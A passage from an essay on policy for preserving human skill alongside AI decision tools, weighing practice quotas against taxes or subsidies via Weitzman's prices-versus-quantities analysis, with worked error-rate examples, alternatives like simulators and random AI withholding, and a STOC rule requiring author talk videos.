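A fault that nobody notices can do more damage. Suppose the machine's error rate rises from 2 to 12 percent and stays there for a year, which adds 10,000 errors. If practised staff notice the fault after about ten weeks and fix it, they prevent about 8,000 of those errors. The rule then breaks even if such a fault has a 3.75 percent chance of occurring each year, or about once in 27 years.

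In general, the break-even chance is:

p = u·N·(h − m)/B

Here u is the unassisted share, N the number of cases a year, h the human error rate, m the machine's normal error rate, and B the number of errors that practice would prevent in a breakdown. The table varies only m.

| Machine's error rate | Extra errors a year | Break-even chance if practice prevents 800 errors | Break-even chance if it prevents 8,000 |
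|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 2% | 300 | 37.5% | 3.75% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 56% | 5.6% |

As the machine improves, the rule becomes more expensive and breakdowns may become less frequent. If breakdowns happened every two or three years, most employers would prepare for them without a law. The case for a mandate therefore depends mainly on rare, very harmful failures, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

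The calculation also assumes there are enough staff, which a quota may not ensure even if it keeps each person competent. People who decide 10,000 cases a year would decide fewer than 1,700 in two months, so the organisation would have to move many others onto the work. A hospital that used AI to cut its readings by 44 percent, and then cut its radiologists to match, could not simply go back to two readers for every mammogram.

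The organisation could avoid most of the 300 extra errors each year by not putting the person's unassisted answer into effect. She could decide the case first, and then the organisation could run the machine and use its answer, with a second person settling important disagreements. People would still decide 10,000 cases, so the practice itself would take no more of their time, but they might try less hard if they knew that their answers did not count. This arrangement also works only for decisions on paper or on a screen, since a pilot practising in a real aircraft, for example, has to carry out the landing.

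The fifth premise is therefore easiest to accept where people can practice without determining the outcome, or where an unnoticed fault could do great harm. It is hardest to accept where the machine is much better than people, its failures are mild, and all practice affects real patients.

### A fixed amount or a price

A government that wants more unassisted practice could require a fixed amount of it. It could also set a price, by taxing each case that an employer handles with AI or by paying for each case that people handle without it. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares these two methods in general terms. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, the choice would not matter, because some price would produce any amount it wanted. The choice matters when the government is unsure of the costs, because fixing the amount leaves the cost uncertain, while setting a price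 leaves the amount uncertain.

Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would be an efficient way to find the cheapest aircraft, but too few might turn up, with disastrous results, and any extra ones would be useless. It is better to order the number needed. His general formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed amount is approximately:

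Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

C″ measures how steeply the cost of one more unit rises as the amount grows. B″ measures how the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit adds less than the one before. The variance σ² measures how unsure the government is about the cost of one more unit. A price is better if Δ is positive. If the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises, Δ is negative and a fixed amount is better.

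For example, suppose an unassisted X-ray costs a hospital more than an assisted one, and the extra cost rises by €2 for each percentage point of the unassisted share. The government pays hospitals €20 for each unassisted X-ray and expects them to do 10 percent that way. If the extra cost is actually €6 higher than the government thought, hospitals will stop at 7 percent. That may not matter if skill declines gradually. But if a share below 8 percent would eventually leave nobody able to teach the work, the payment will have failed. Requiring 10 percent would preserve the skill, though the extra cost to hospitals would be up to €26 per unassisted X-ray instead of €20.

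This supports a fixed minimum near Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone, and a price well above it. But skill is a stock, and Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extend Weitzman's analysis to harms that depend on a stock. For greenhouse gases, they find that a price produces several times the expected net benefit of a fixed quantity. One year's emissions hardly change the amount already in the atmosphere, so missing the target for a year does little harm. A year of too little practice may also do little harm to a skill that fades slowly. The argument for a fixed amount is stronger for a skill that fades within months or is already scarce.

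Quotas are not always the better choice for fisheries either. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later found taxes preferable to quotas when regulators are unsure how the fish stock renews itself. A tax lets the regulator leave the number of fish it wants in the sea, which a quota cannot guarantee. Regulators are just as unsure how much practice renews a skill. One solution is to test the skill and require more practice from people who do poorly.

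Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's argument for fixed amounts assumes a single tax rate. They argue that a tax that rises with the expected harm is better than regulating the amount. For oversight capacity, the tax would rise steeply as an employer's share of unassisted work fell toward the level where oversight is at risk. The reasoning is sound, but the government would have to put a figure on the harm from a rare failure of oversight, and nobody has a good estimate. Weitzman also notes that a price is at a disadvantage when it is easy to check whether someone has met a set level but hard to measure exactly how much they have done. This is often true of unassisted practice, since an inspector can more easily check that a radiologist passed a test than verify every case the hospital reports as unassisted.

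Employers could also trade their obligations, so that one hospital pays another to do its share of unassisted readings. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed amounts can be more efficient than tradable ones if the goods are not perfect substitutes. Radiologists in another city may substitute well for local ones in finding a fault in software that both hospitals use, but not when the local system stops and patients are waiting.

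### Other ways to keep people in practice

A quota on live work is only one way to preserve a skill, and often not the best one.

| Instrument | What it does best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators and archived cases | Give practice at rare failures without risk to anyone | Do not reveal faults in the live system |
| Periodic unassisted tests | Measure whether people still have the skill | Give little practice by themselves |
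| AI withheld at random | Gives ordinary practice and compares people with the machine | Some people may get a worse decision |
| A small paid reserve of experts | Keeps a few people fully competent | Too few people to take over all the work |
| A levy on automation | Raises money and discourages some automation | Does not ensure that anyone practises |

Archived cases are particularly useful where errors or diseases are rare. A US physician who reads the minimum of 960 screening mammograms in two years will see about six cancers. A set of 60 archived mammograms that includes 20 cancers would show her more than six years' worth of cancers in a few sessions, and she could learn immediately which she had missed. But she would know that cancers were unusually common in the set, so the sessions could not fully replace ordinary reading.

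Withholding AI at random reveals faults better. In the invented example above, suppose people decide a random 1 percent of cases before anyone sees the machine's answer. They would normally disagree with the machine in about 7 percent of those cases. If its error rate rose to 12 percent, they would disagree in about 16 percent. Over ten weeks, they would decide about 190 cases, and the number of disagreements would rise from about 13 to about 30. An organisation that counted disagreements would notice the increase, so a 1 percent sample would be enough to detect this particular fault. People would decide only a tenth as many cases as under the 10 percent rule, and a small expert reserve could do the work.

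A reserve that handled 1,000 cases a year could not take over 16,000 in two months. It could investigate the fault and retrain other staff, which might be enough for a tax office but not for an emergency department, where staff need broader practice. Simulators can provide much of that practice. Withholding AI at random also becomes harder to justify once a trial such as MASAI has found that AI does better. Hospitals can avoid most of this difficulty by running the AI after the doctor has recorded her own answer.

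Several recent proposals in medicine combine these methods. Elnaeem recommends that sonographers learn to scan and measure without AI before they use it, and that they have periodic unassisted practice and assessment afterwards, with continuing education that includes scenarios with the AI switched off. Yin and Ho (2026), in *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, urge physicians to set aside time for practice without AI and to use simulation. Sánchez proposes periodic audits of unassisted performance but calls this a research question, because nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a decline they could detect. These proposals are untested, but they are more useful than a general call for human oversight because they specify what people should practise.

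The STOC rule, by contrast, lets AI take part throughout. Authors may use AI in their research and to prepare the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear and give the talk. The talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. If the authors do not upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

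The rule requires understanding rather than a set number of cases, as a practice quota would. This suits a field in which AI can solve problems that its users could not. It preserves some ability to judge what a result means and which question to ask next, without making anyone give up a better tool. The committee itself had narrower aims: fewer and better submissions, and speakers who could answer questions about their papers.

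An author can fairly easily pass the test without much understanding, because she can rehearse a script written by AI and nobody asks her questions. The videos also take time to mark. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. If each video lasts 25 minutes, they would total almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. A few minutes of live questions would be a better test but would take more organising. Even a good explanation would not show that the author could have found the proof herself.
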